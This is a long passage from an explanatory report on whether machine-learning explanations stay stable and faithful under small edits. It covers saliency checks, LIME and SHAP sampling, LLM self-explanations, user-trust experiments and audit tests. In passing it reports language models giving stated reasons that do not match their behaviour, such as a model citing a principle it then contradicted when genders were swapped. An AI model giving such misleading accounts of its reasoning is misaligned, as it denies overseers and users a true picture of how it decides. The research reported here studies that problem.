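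A method that fails the test may still suit some uses. *Sanity Checks* used ordinary classification tasks, but *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided BackProp marked the right object in these images and passed. The test is still in use; *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new kind of image classifier.

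A company that trains its own credit model can apply this idea by training a copy on shuffled outcomes and explaining both models' decisions on the same applicants. If the main reasons mostly match, they come from something other than what the original model learned about repayment. A customer with only black-box access can't run this test but can ask the supplier for the result.

### A model that switches between two fields

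An accurate explanation has to change when the model starts using something else, even if the edit that caused the switch was tiny. Take a model with three fields:

output = B if A is above zero, and C otherwise

Suppose B and C are both 0.8. If A is 0.01, the model returns B. If A is −0.01, it returns C. The output is 0.8 both times. Leave-one-out, with zero standing in for a missing value, gives these scores:

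| Field removed | Score when A = 0.01 | Score when A = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 |

B goes from having all the influence to having none, so this flip does not come from a near tie, as the one in the payment example did. An explanation that kept naming B would be more stable but false, and anyone who changed B because of it would see the output stay at 0.8.

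Field A scores zero in both columns, although it determines which of the other fields the model uses. A fuller explanation would be "B, because A is above zero". If SHAP compares the record with one made up of zeros, it gives B and C 0.4 each when A is 0.01, because setting A to zero switches the model to C. When A is −0.01, C gets the whole 0.8. SHAP therefore shows a smaller change than leave-one-out, but only because it gives C credit when A is 0.01, where changing C alone would not affect the output.

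Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, looked for this kind of switching in text models. To know which words a model had used without trusting an attribution method, they built a two-part classifier. The first part picked about a fifth of the words in a film review, and the second chose the label from those words alone, with 85.6% accuracy. They then searched for synonym swaps that kept the label but changed the picked words as much as possible.

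After swaps affecting 10% of the words, 31.8% of the reviews had a version in which the old and new picks shared no words, even with synonyms counted as the same word. At 20%, the figure rose to 50.5%. Keeping the label did little to ensure that the reasoning stayed the same. Ju and colleagues point out that with only two labels, even a model that reasoned at random would keep its label half the time.

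Routine noise would cause such complete changes less often than a deliberate search would. The reviews were also short, so the classifier may have picked only a few words from each. The part that picked the words read the whole review, so words it left out could still affect the choice, much as field A does.

The Workday results on word highlights may have a similar explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that the top word changed in about 47% of the encoder cases where the label stayed the same. Leave-one-out measures how strongly a model reacts when each word is removed, so in those cases, ties aside, the encoder was reacting most strongly to the removal of a different word. By that test, the highlights were accurate both before and after the change, and the encoder itself was unstable. Zhang and colleagues did not check the highlights with any other test of faithfulness. The lower flip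 rates they found for decoder LLMs are therefore evidence that those models respond more steadily, but they don't show that the highlights are more accurate.

### Four systems an auditor might meet

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Points-based loan scorecard | Lender's model with a one-year rule |
| **Unfaithful** | Staff-retention software with template reasons | Payment screening with too few samples |

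The bank refuses an applicant based on its scorecard, which lists high credit use as the main reason. She lost 22 points for credit use and 9 for the next factor, so rounding her income doesn't change the order of the reasons. When the auditor replaces her credit use with an average figure, she gets the 22 points back. The auditor can accept the reason as a true account of the decision and compare it with the reasons in other files. The auditor still has to check whether her credit-use figure was right and whether the bank should be using that factor.

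The staff-retention software predicts which employees will leave. To explain each prediction, the supplier's template names whichever of commute, overtime and pay is furthest from the company average. For one employee, the reason is "long commute" every month. When the auditor changes the commute in her record from 40 miles to five, the risk score stays at 0.71. Changing her age from 58 to 35 lowers it to 0.44. If tests on other records give similar results, the auditor should conclude that none of the logged reasons is evidence about the model. If an earlier review cleared the software because age never appeared among the reasons, the company would have to repeat that review.

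The lender's model judges people who have banked there for at least a year on their account behaviour, and everyone else on a credit agency's file. One applicant opened her account almost exactly a year ago. When a clerk changes the opening date to two days later, the main reason changes from overdrafts to missed payments, while the risk score barely changes. The auditor's tests confirm both reasons. It would be a mistake to ask for a more stable explanation, because the change revealed the one-year rule. The auditor should find out how many applicants are close to the cut-off, whether the lender can justify it, and whether refusal notices mention it. This applicant will pass the one-year mark within days, so a notice that names only missed payments could be out of date before she reapplies.

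The payment-screening tool uses LIME with only 50 samples per record to save money. Rerunning it on an unchanged record often produces a different top word, and deleting that word lowers the model's confidence no more than deleting a random one. The auditor should disregard these explanations and ask the company to stop displaying them until it has fixed the method. The flags may still be sound, but to check them the auditor needs a sample of payments that somebody has investigated.

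### Reasons that language models write

A language model can give the same plausible explanation regardless of what caused its answer, so consistent wording is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful. Testing whether the stated reason predicts the model's other answers gives better evidence.

In February 2026, Mayne and colleagues published results from their counterfactual test, in which an observer model predicts another model's answer for a similar record. Reading the explanations removed between 11.0% and 36.5% of the observers' errors, depending on which of the 18 models had written them, and raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. By subject, the reduction in errors ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes records. Very small models did worse, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

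Some explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. Mayne and colleagues published the rates at which this happened for ten models, ranging from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, explaining that its principle was to avoid taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

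That example suggests a hidden preference, but on business-like data the models seem to have had a more ordinary difficulty in describing how they used the factors most relevant to the task. When they predicted people's incomes, they gave misleading explanations more often if the two records differed in education or occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had no such effect.

Randomness in a model's answers explains only part of the remaining error. If a model answers the same question differently on different runs, no explanation can predict every answer. For one Qwen model, a perfect predictor could have removed 77.8% of the errors, while the model's explanations removed 35.6%.

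The study also bears on whether the explanations contained anything specific to the model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation by a model from a different family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Errors removed by its own explanations | Errors removed by another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
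| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Between 88% and 95% of the benefit remained after the swap, so most of it came from reading a reasonable case for the answer, which any capable model could write. A model's own explanation had a small but consistent advantage. This is evidence against the strongest form of an argument by Herrewijnen and colleagues, who call self-explanations "questionably faithful" partly on the grounds that language models have no access to the process that produced their answers.

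People can also predict a model better with its explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked human participants and two AI judges to predict a model's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations helped both the people and the judges, but the size of the gain depended on the test. The gain averaged about 31 percentage points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one, which had less room to improve. The judges also differed in which type of follow-up question worked best. On one type, which had yes-or-no answers, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing. It could apparently decline to guess, so some of its gain may have come from answering more often.

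### Changing when it matters

A good test should reward an explanation for holding still after a trivial edit and for changing after an important one. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, make this distinction for a model's answers. They edited either a question or the reasoning the model had written before answering, and rated each edit from 0, for no meaningful change, to 3, for a change that clearly supports a different answer. Their summary score, published in September 2026, is:

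overall self-consistency = share of answers that change after strong edits − share that change after trivial edits

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed its answer after 84% of strong edits to science questions and about 15% of trivial ones. When researchers edited its written reasoning instead, it changed its answer after only 29% of strong edits and about 4% of trivial ones. The model was more stable in the second test, but it often kept an answer that its own reasoning no longer supported, which a test with only trivial edits would have missed.

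Older tests often failed to distinguish an explanation's stability from its accuracy. In the existing datasets that Le and colleagues examined, more than half of the edited reasoning contained only weak changes, so a model that kept its answer may have been right to do so.

The same subtraction could be applied to explanations. The screen that always shows "income" would score zero because it never changes after either kind of edit, and so would a screen that showed a new reason every time. Deciding which edits are strong is difficult. Le and colleagues used an AI judge whose ratings agreed closely with a person's, but in the switching model any reader would rate a move from 0.01 to −0.01 as trivial. The accurate explanation would then score lower for changing. Only testing the model can show whether an edit matters to it.

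Le and colleagues add that even a self-consistent explanation may be unfaithful, because the model could have reached the same answer in another way.

### Is stability evidence of faithfulness?

In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) treat stability as one of several signs of faithfulness. They argue that if a model responds similarly to two inputs, a faithful method should not rank their words very differently. To test this, they replaced words with synonyms that kept the model's score within a set limit, and searched for the replacements that changed the ranking most. Their stability score is the correlation between the old and new rankings, where 1 means the same order.

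They also measured comprehensiveness, the fall in the model's score when the top words are removed, so their results show how far the two properties went together. These are averages over three datasets for BERT:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Occlusion (similar to leave-one-out) | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| VaPGD (Yin and colleagues' own method) | 0.30 | 0.85 |
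| Gradient × input | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Random scores | 0.14 | −0.33 |

LIME found the most influential words but had the least stable rankings of the eight methods that the researchers ran on BERT, not counting random scores. Across all eight, the rank correlation between faithfulness and stability is only 0.12. Without LIME it rises to 0.68, so the more stable of the other seven methods tended to be more faithful. Eight methods, several of them closely related, are too few to settle whether the two properties go together.

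An older kind of network provided a clearer counterexample. On news articles, a method that ranks words by the size of their gradients gave very stable rankings, with a stability score of 0.81. But removing its top words lowered the network's score by 0.061, about the same as removing random words (0.062). This is partly because words that count against the label can also have large gradients, and removing them doesn't lower the score. Even so, a clerk who took the top words as reasons for the label would have been misled.

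The comprehensiveness figures are also open to question. Ju and colleagues point out that a removal test is itself a kind of attribution method and favours methods that resemble it. They could make any of three methods come out best by changing how the test removed words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* similarly calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because different tests rely on different assumptions. A weak correlation between stability and one imperfect measure therefore doesn't prove that stability is uninformative.

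In their May 2026 position paper, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues go further than Yin and colleagues. They argue that robust explanations should help uncover faithful ones, but they require an explanation to hold for inputs unlike the training data as well as to have a low flip rate. In their example, a model translating "the doctor" into Spanish has to choose a gender, and it chooses the masculine form. One part of the network is active whenever it does so. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, that part could be responding to the profession or to the gender. Both explanations fit every familiar sentence equally well, so telling them apart requires unfamiliar sentences.

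Lee and colleagues accept that reproducible explanations are "necessary but not sufficient" as a basis for changing a model. If all of a lender's self-employed applicants had applied in a branch, for instance, "self-employed" and "applied in a branch" would be equally stable reasons until a self-employed person applied online.

Schuster and Boge (2025) argue in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that a trustworthy explanation must be robust in two ways: each method should be consistent across related cases, and different methods should agree. They warn, however, that all the methods may agree on a wrong explanation. Agreement is most persuasive when the methods have different weaknesses, but leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP share a weakness because all three remove parts of the input.

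The value of passing a stability test depends on how often unfaithful explanations also pass. Suppose half of the tools a company is considering are faithful, and 90% of the faithful ones pass. If only 30% of the unfaithful tools pass, a tool that passes has a 75% chance of being faithful. But if most of the unfaithful tools use fixed templates, and 95% of all unfaithful tools pass, the chance is 49%, slightly lower than the 50% before the test. A stability test therefore helps rule out methods with too much random sampling, but is almost no help in ruling out tools that use a fixed template.

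Failing a stability test does not necessarily mean an explanation is inaccurate, because the instability may come from the model, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge and Ju and colleagues stress. Subhash and colleagues recommend requiring explanations to be faithful to the model, then making them as stable as that requirement allows. Without that requirement, a limit on how fast explanations can change would also suppress changes when a small edit to the input reverses the decision, which is when an applicant most needs a new reason.

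## Do people notice when explanations shift?

Zhang and colleagues and Văduva and colleagues both argue that inconsistent reasons undermine trust, but neither team tested this on users. A proper test would show the same people at least two explanations, keep the model's decisions the same, and vary only how much the reasons differ. Only a few experiments come close to this design.

### After an announced update

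Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, ran three experiments with a total of 1,167 crowd workers in the United States. Each participant made 30 predictions with a model's help. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw the model's answer and the two factors that had influenced it most according to SHAP, and then gave a final answer. Halfway through, the researchers announced that the model was being updated.

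In the second half, all three groups saw the same predictions but were given different reasons. The first group saw the two factors that the old model would have given. For the second group, about one of the two factors was new, and for the third, both were nearly always new.

The first experiment was about whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most people know little about. The other two were about whether borrowers would default. Before running these, the researchers asked 184 people which facts about a loan seemed relevant. In one loan experiment, the explanations began with odd reasons, such as the borrower's home state and the month they opened their first credit account, and changed to sensible ones, such as income and credit score. The other loan experiment used the reverse order.

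Many participants barely noticed when the model's reasons changed. They were asked whether the updated model used very different factors. In the mushroom task, participants whose reasons had changed almost completely scored only 0.20 standard deviations higher than those whose reasons had stayed the same, a difference that could be due to chance. In the loan task, the difference was 0.42 standard deviations when the reasons became sensible, and there was no reliable difference when they became odd.

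People could notice a change only if they remembered the old reasons. The first half of each experiment repeated three patterns, such as "good credit score and low loan amount, so no default", but only 330 of the 1,167 participants correctly answered all three questions about them. Among those 330, the differences ranged from 0.43 to 0.98 standard deviations.

The next table compares participants whose reasons changed almost completely with those whose reasons stayed the same. The effects are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

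| Experiment | Participants | Stated trust | Satisfaction | Adoption of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 361 | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Loans, odd reasons became sensible | 394 | +0.27 (−0.004 to 0.53) | +0.38 (0.12 to 0.63) | No reliable effect |
| Loans, sensible reasons became odd | 412 | −0.20 (−0.41 to 0.02) | −0.39 (−0.60 to −0.17) | No reliable effect |

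Trust rose or fell with the quality of the new reasons. If any change of reasons damaged trust, it should have fallen in all three experiments. Both intervals for trust just include zero, but the effects were larger (+0.52 and −0.52) and clearly different from zero among participants who had learned the old patterns. People seem to have cared much more about whether the reasons made sense to them than about whether they matched last week's.

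Wang and Yin point out that they made the changes as obvious as possible, so subtler ones are even less likely to affect how often people adopt a model's answers. That is reasonable for updates, but the announcement of the update also gave participants an innocent explanation for the new reasons. A clerk who corrects a typo and sees the highlight move gets no such explanation. Among participants who had learned the old patterns, those who noticed more change tended to think the new model was more accurate, perhaps because they expected updates to be improvements.

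### After a small edit to the record

In *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested a situation closer to the clerk's typo. They recruited 30 people through their social networks at the University of Technology Sydney and asked them to predict students' grades from ten facts, such as study time and absences. In the stability tasks, participants saw a student's record with a LIME chart of the main factors. The researchers then made two small changes to the record and showed an updated chart after each. The factors' weights hardly moved in the stable version but moved a great deal in the unstable one. The researchers had simulated these shifts in weight by hand, so their size may not be typical of LIME.

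Participants answered five questions about their trust after each task, and their answers did not differ significantly between the two versions. The paper's measure of "behaviour-based trust" was higher with stable charts (t = 3.84). With 30 participants, that is a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large.

This measure has a misleading name, because it is the share of a participant's decisions that were appropriate. Somebody who rightly ignored a bad chart would score as trusting it. The result therefore suggests that people decide better when the charts are stable, but it isn't evidence about trust. It also rests on very little data, since each participant did only two tasks with stable charts and two with unstable ones.

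The same study compared accurate charts with ones the researchers had deliberately made inaccurate. Neither measure differed significantly between the two, whether the charts came from LIME or SHAP, but participants made more appropriate decisions with accurate or inaccurate charts than with no chart. Participants also had a ranking of the factors' true importance, which may have kept the inaccurate charts from misleading them. With 30 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

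In the loan experiments, changing reasons affected what people said about the model but not what they did, while the student-grade study found the reverse. Much of this conflict comes from a difference in measures, because Wang and Yin counted how often people agreed with the model and Wang and colleagues counted how often people were right. Stated and behavioural trust can also differ for psychological reasons. Papenmeier and colleagues found that participants followed faithful highlights more than random ones without reporting more trust. They suggest that people think carefully when they fill in a questionnaire but may follow advice without much thought.

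### Two models or two teaching assistants

Experts who see conflicting reasons side by side react more strongly. Swamy (2025) interviewed 20 specialists in the science of learning, all with more than five years' experience, for *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, a thesis at the Swiss university EPFL. Five of the interviews were pilots, and Swamy analysed the other 15. The specialists imagined teaching a course with over 100 students and getting advice about three of them, either from two human teaching assistants or from two models. Both models had the same design, were 96.65% accurate and had the same information as the assistants.

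The disagreement grew from one student to the next. For the first student, both advisers thought the student was struggling but gave slightly different reasons. For the second, their reasons were completely different. For the third, they also disagreed about whether the student was struggling.

The specialists trusted the models less as the disagreement grew. Their trust dropped considerably at the second student, where the prediction was the same and only the reasons differed. Their trust in the assistants stayed level throughout. All 15 could believe that two assistants might agree that a student was struggling and give different reasons, but three could not imagine this of two models with the same design. But equally accurate models often rely on different factors, as the retrained credit and text models show.

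The specialists gave several reasons for the double standard. Many said assistants know students personally, and some said models should be objective. One would trust a well-trained model more than a person but in return would "expect models to be coherent in their predictions". Several also noted that a model cannot add detail beyond its data, whereas a teacher can ask two assistants why they disagree.

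When the assistants gave completely different reasons, the specialists tended to prefer the one whose reasons were easier to act on, and only four of the 15 did not trust that assistant. This preference is understandable, but how easy a reason is to act on does not show whether it is true. When planning help for a student, some specialists also used reasons from a model they had just said they did not trust.

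Fifteen interviews cannot show how common these reactions are. The specialists also seem to have seen the cases in order of increasing disagreement, with the assistants before the models, so the order may explain some of the fall in trust. Disagreement between two models is also not quite the same as one model changing its reason after a typo. The clerk in the payment example may find the change more disturbing, because there is no other model to blame.

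### Answers that contradict themselves

Language models can also give conflicting reasons within a single answer. Kim and colleagues found such contradictions in three of the 12 explanations ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers in their experiment, and in none of the 12 it wrote for right answers. In one explanation, ChatGPT claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put just under half of South Americans in Brazil.

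Participants agreed with a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Nineteen participants said they went against contradictory answers. Yet most people who saw a contradiction still accepted the answer, even though the text was short and needed no special knowledge.

The contradictions had arisen naturally, so they were tied to three particular questions, and people may have had better hunches about those questions. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) removed this problem by preparing four versions of the answer to each of 12 questions: right or wrong, and consistent or contradictory. In August 2025, 604 US adults who rarely or occasionally used language models each saw eight answers, two of each type, assigned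 at random. Participants agreed with 85.2% of the consistent answers and 62.3% of the contradictory ones.

So contradictions reduce reliance, but in this experiment they didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong, because right answers contained them as often as wrong ones. For example, one correct answer included the claim that divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, and a later claim that the government had banned diving there. A reader could reasonably have rejected this correct answer because of the contradiction.

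Chen and colleagues also showed some participants a short video beforehand. Those whose video presented language models as machines and described how they generate text agreed with 87.3% of consistent answers but only 57.1% of contradictory ones, a wider gap than in the sample as a whole. The videos had no significant effect on overall reliance. A little training may therefore help people react to contradictions without making them more suspicious in general.

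Contradictions within one answer are much easier to spot than shifts between cases, because the reader sees both statements together. *User Perceptions of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning* examined inconsistency across several answers. Thirty-one graduate students did verbal reasoning exercises with a simulated chatbot whose answers varied in style, and some were long, ambiguous or badly structured. Students who noticed more inconsistency reported more damage to their trust (rank correlation 0.62), but their reported trust had no relation to how many exercises they got right. Students reported both the inconsistency and the damage to trust themselves, so a generally dissatisfied student would score high on both. The experiment also varied how the answers were written rather than the reasons given for a decision.

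### What the clerk sees and what the auditor sees

In most of these experiments, the researchers showed people conflicting reasons close together, which rarely happens in office work. To notice a shift, a clerk has to see the same record twice, or two very similar ones, remember the first reason and read the second. People often fail to do even the last of these. Most of Spillner and colleagues' participants missed an instruction hidden in an explanation for a decision they already agreed with.

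Suppose ten clerks handle 10,000 flagged payments a year. Of these, 200 come back after a correction, still flagged, and the highlight has moved in 40 of them. If the software assigns returning records at random, only about 20 go back to the clerk who saw them first, and about four of those have a new highlight. If clerks remember the old highlight half the time, the team notices about two shifts a year, and a clerk who sees a single shift probably takes it for a glitch. If the company kept both versions, an auditor who sorts the log by record number finds all 40 in an afternoon and can calculate that the highlight moved in 20% of the returned records.

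This may be why the complaints that Zhang and colleagues describe came from auditors. Ratings from Swamy's specialists fit the same pattern. The specialists rated the importance of consistent explanations at 3.66 out of 5 when they imagined tutoring one student, 4.53 for teaching a class of 30, and 4.8 for running a school of 200. The number of students may not be the only cause, since the stakes and the type of decision also differed between these roles.

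People who build models often compare explanations as part of their job. Of the 25 data scientists in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They judged disagreement by the top factors, their order, and whether each factor counted for or against the prediction. All but one thought that the scores could not be compared directly between methods. Experienced readers therefore look for changes such as a different top word, while a change in the size of the scores may mean little to them.

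The people most affected by a decision usually see the fewest explanations. A vendor with one blocked payment gets one reason and has nothing to compare it with. A refused applicant sees a shift only if she applies again, and then she may assume that a change in her circumstances caused it.

A lack of complaints from clerks or customers is therefore weak evidence that a system's explanations are stable. There would be about as few complaints if the explanations changed in one of every five corrected records.

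### Should a visible shift lower trust?

A company that wants people to trust its system has an incentive to hide shifts in its explanations. It could save the first explanation and show it again after every correction, or fix the random seed so that a sampling method repeats the same explanation. Neither would make the model more stable or the explanation more accurate. The clerk would still trust "urgent" as the reason and would no longer see the shift, which was the only sign that "new" mattered just as much.

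*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) showed people several answers to the same question. One participant said of a single answer, "I'm more inclined to trust it because I don't know any better". A set of different answers suggested to the participant that the model had no idea what it was talking about, even though the model was just as unreliable when it gave only one answer.

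Seeing inconsistency can also help people understand. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) found that readers who saw inconsistent AI outputs thought the system was less capable but understood the material better, especially when they read two passages. In interviews before Kim and colleagues' main experiment, ChatGPT told one participant that Tesla had launched its first car in 2008, then later changed the year to 2006. The participant noticed, questioned it over three more rounds and reached the right answer. Other participants grew more confident when ChatGPT repeated the same answer, but repetition is a poor test of accuracy because a model can also repeat mistakes.

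Hiding disagreement also creates room for abuse. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) warns that when a decision has several explanations, a dishonest developer can pick the one that best justifies an unfair outcome. The same review notes that auditors have used disagreement between explanations as a starting point, because it can indicate a fragile model. If the company removes the disagreement from the screen and the log, nobody can investigate it.

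Yet people can also lose trust that the system deserves. A clerk should doubt a flag more after its reason shifts only if shifts are more common when the flag is wrong. Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and small edits change the reason in 15% of the right cases and 30% of the wrong ones. The reason then shifts in 135 right cases and 30 wrong ones, so a shift raises the chance of an error from 10% to 18%. The clerk should look more carefully at those cases but should not reject them all, because most are still right. If the reason shifted in 15% of both groups, the chance of an error would stay at 10%, and the clerk would have no grounds for extra doubt.

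None of these experiments measured how often decisions are wrong when their explanations shift. A company could find out by making small edits to old cases whose correct outcomes it knows. Until then, it can't tell whether users who lose trust after an explanation shifts are overreacting.

Doubt about the reason is easier to justify than doubt about the flag itself. When the highlight moves between two words with nearly equal influence, the flag may be as sound as before, but the clerk was wrong to treat "urgent" as the whole explanation. Wang and Yin suggest that after an update, the system should point out which parts of an explanation have changed and why. In the payment example, the screen could show that "urgent" and "new" had almost equal influence and that their order switched after the correction. The clerk would then have no new reason to distrust the flag, and would know to phone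 the vendor about the bank details as well as the deadline.

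## How can explanations be tested and made more stable, and does accuracy suffer?

Before a company can show the clerk that "urgent" and "new" are nearly tied, it has to measure how much small edits change its explanations. It can do this with black-box access, using corrections its staff have already made.

### A test on real corrections

1. Collect pairs of records from before and after a correction, such as a fixed misspelling, a rounded amount or a filled-in field.
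2. Ask two people who know the work to sort the edits into those that should change the reason and those that should not, without showing them the explanations.
3. Explain each original record twice, to see how often the reason changes with no edit at all.
4. Explain the corrected record, and count how often the main reason changed where the decision stayed the same.
5. Check the faithfulness of both explanations, the one from before the edit and the one from after it.

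People need to sort the edits because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. One wrong digit in an account number matters more than a reworded greeting. Le and colleagues compared automatic ratings of edits with a person's, and found that a standard measure of how much two texts differ in meaning had almost no correlation with the person's ratings. For instance, calling bacon a vegetable changes the meaning of a sentence a lot but can leave the surrounding argument intact. An AI judge given the question and the rating guide reached a correlation of 0.89, so a company could use one to sort thousands of edits after checking it against people on a sample.

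A second person independently rated some of the same edits. The two raters' agreement was 0.86 for edited questions and 0.65 for edited reasoning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed mostly about edits of medium strength. A company can report those edits separately instead of forcing them into one group. It should also keep the edits that ought to change the reason, because without them a system that always gives the same templated reason would pass the test.

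If the company has too few real corrections, it can add artificial ones from a published catalogue such as Tran's. Tran ran 63 of the tool's edits repeatedly with the same settings and got identical output every time, so a supplier could repeat the customer's test exactly.

The rerun on unedited records is the baseline for the fourth step. In most of Patel's tests with LIME, grouping ages had no more effect than a rerun, so comparing a single LIME chart from before the change with one from after could not have distinguished the effect from noise. The rerun should use the live system's settings. Zhang and colleagues made their models as deterministic as possible, which isolates the effect of the edits, but users of a live system that samples at random will see more changes than such a test detects.

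To check faithfulness, the tester can remove the top-ranked word from each version and compare the fall in confidence with the fall from removing a random word. Leave-one-out scores are measured this way, so they would pass automatically. The tester should check them with a different change, such as replacing words with neutral ones or removing several words together.

Instability can also be evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. Suppose an explanation implies that removing "urgent" would lower the model's confidence by 0.20 before the text is edited and by 0.05 afterwards. If the edit changes neither the model's confidence with the word nor its confidence without it, the true drop is the same in both versions, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong by 0.075 or more. Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that if an explanation changes much more than the model's outputs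 do, its infidelity must be high for at least one input in the neighbourhood.

### How many records are enough?

A flip rate from a sample has a margin of error, which for a 95% confidence interval is roughly:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(flip rate × (1 − flip rate) ÷ number of cases)

With 200 cases and a flip rate of 10%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200), or about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 14%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. If none of the 200 reasons flips, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

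The formula assumes 200 separate records. Editing twenty records ten times each provides less information, because if a record has two nearly equal factors, its explanation may flip under most of its edits. If a company edits each record several times, it should calculate the margin by resampling whole records.

An acceptable average can hide a serious problem. Suppose 150 of the 200 edits corrected spelling and 50 filled in a missing field:

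| Edit | Cases | Flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling corrected | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| Missing field filled in | 50 | 14 | 28% |
| All | 200 | 20 | 10% |

A company that published only the 10% would not learn that incomplete forms cause most of the trouble. With only 50 incomplete forms, the 28% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the next step would be to collect more. The report should also list the individual records that changed most, such as those where the old main reason dropped out of the top five. Tran found a similar problem with average accuracy. Swapping easily confused words changed around fifty of each model's answers, but accuracy stayed almost the same because the swaps corrected about as many answers as they made wrong.

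Statistical significance is not a good substitute for these figures. Nearly every difference in Patel's tests was significant, including shifts too small to change the top three factors.

### More samples

If the reason changes on a rerun, the cheapest remedy is often to draw more samples. The random error in a sampled score shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the number needed depends heavily on how close the top two factors are. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, estimate it as:

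samples per factor = (z ÷ gap)² × (variance of first factor's samples + variance of second factor's samples)

Here z is 1.96 for an error rate of 5%. In the payment example, the SHAP scores of "urgent" and "new" were 0.255 and 0.245, a gap of 0.01. If single samples have a standard deviation of 0.1, determining which word ranks higher takes about 770 samples for each word. A gap of 0.04 would take 48 per word.

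A company can't keep sampling until one factor appears to lead, because each extra check adds another chance of a false lead. Goldwasser and Hooker's StableSHAP avoids this by discarding the old samples for two factors whose order is in doubt before drawing new ones. It also concentrates its sampling where the order is unclear. For one census record, marital status clearly ranked first and needed only the first 100 samples. The researchers tested the method on neural networks for five datasets, explaining each of 30 inputs per dataset 50 times. With the permitted error rate set at 10%, it returned the wrong top two or top five factors in at most 10% of the runs for any input.

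Some rankings are too close to settle with a reasonable amount of computation. On German credit data, ordinary sampling could not confirm even the top factor for more than a quarter of the inputs at the 5% level. Another procedure could identify the five most important factors on all five datasets, but at a 10% error rate it could not establish their order on any dataset.

Exact calculation removes sampling error and is practical for short texts and tree models. But if the reason changes because the model itself responds to a typo, neither exact calculation nor more samples will prevent the change. More samples would make the company more certain that the reason had changed.

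### Averaging over nearby records

Another remedy is to explain many slightly altered copies of a record and combine the results. For image classifiers, a common version called SmoothGrad adds random noise to the picture and averages the gradients, typically over 10 to 50 copies. For the payment record, a company could add small typing errors to the text and run leave-one-out on each copy:

| Copy | Score for "urgent" | Score for "new" |
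|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 5, with "urgent" misspelt | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Median | 0.19 | 0.18 |

One damaged copy is enough to put "new" first when the scores are averaged, but "urgent" stays first if the median, the middle value, is used instead. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) uses the median partly for this reason. The median also allows uncertainty to be measured without assuming a bell curve. Each copy's score has an even chance of falling above or below the true median, so the chance that all five fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. The range from lowest to highest score is therefore a 94% confidence interval, which runs from 0.02 to 0.21 for "urgent" and from 0.17 to 0.20 for "new". The intervals overlap, so five copies are too few to say which word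 matters more.

Gan and colleagues applied their method to several explanation methods for images. It made the explanations more stable and only slightly affected their faithfulness for the original image. Faithfulness measured on noisy images rose significantly. For one method that explains text classifiers, all of the researchers' measures improved.

Explaining the five copies of the seven-word payment line takes 40 queries instead of 8. A company with access to the model's internals can smooth explanations with less computation. Dombrowski and colleagues calculate the explanation from a copy of the network with the sharp corners in each unit's response rounded off. This takes one pass through the network, and it largely restored the original explanations of photographs they had manipulated. However, the explanation then describes a slightly different network from the one that made the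 decision.

### Smoother or simpler models

Training a smoother model avoids that mismatch, because the model that makes the decisions is also the one being explained. In adversarial training, the developer searches for the small changes to each training example that most worsen the model's performance, then trains the model to get the changed examples right. Yeh and colleagues showed that this also discourages outputs that rise steeply or bend sharply. If a model's output doesn't bend at all, its gradient is the same everywhere and describes the model perfectly, so less bending can make gradient explanations steadier and more faithful.

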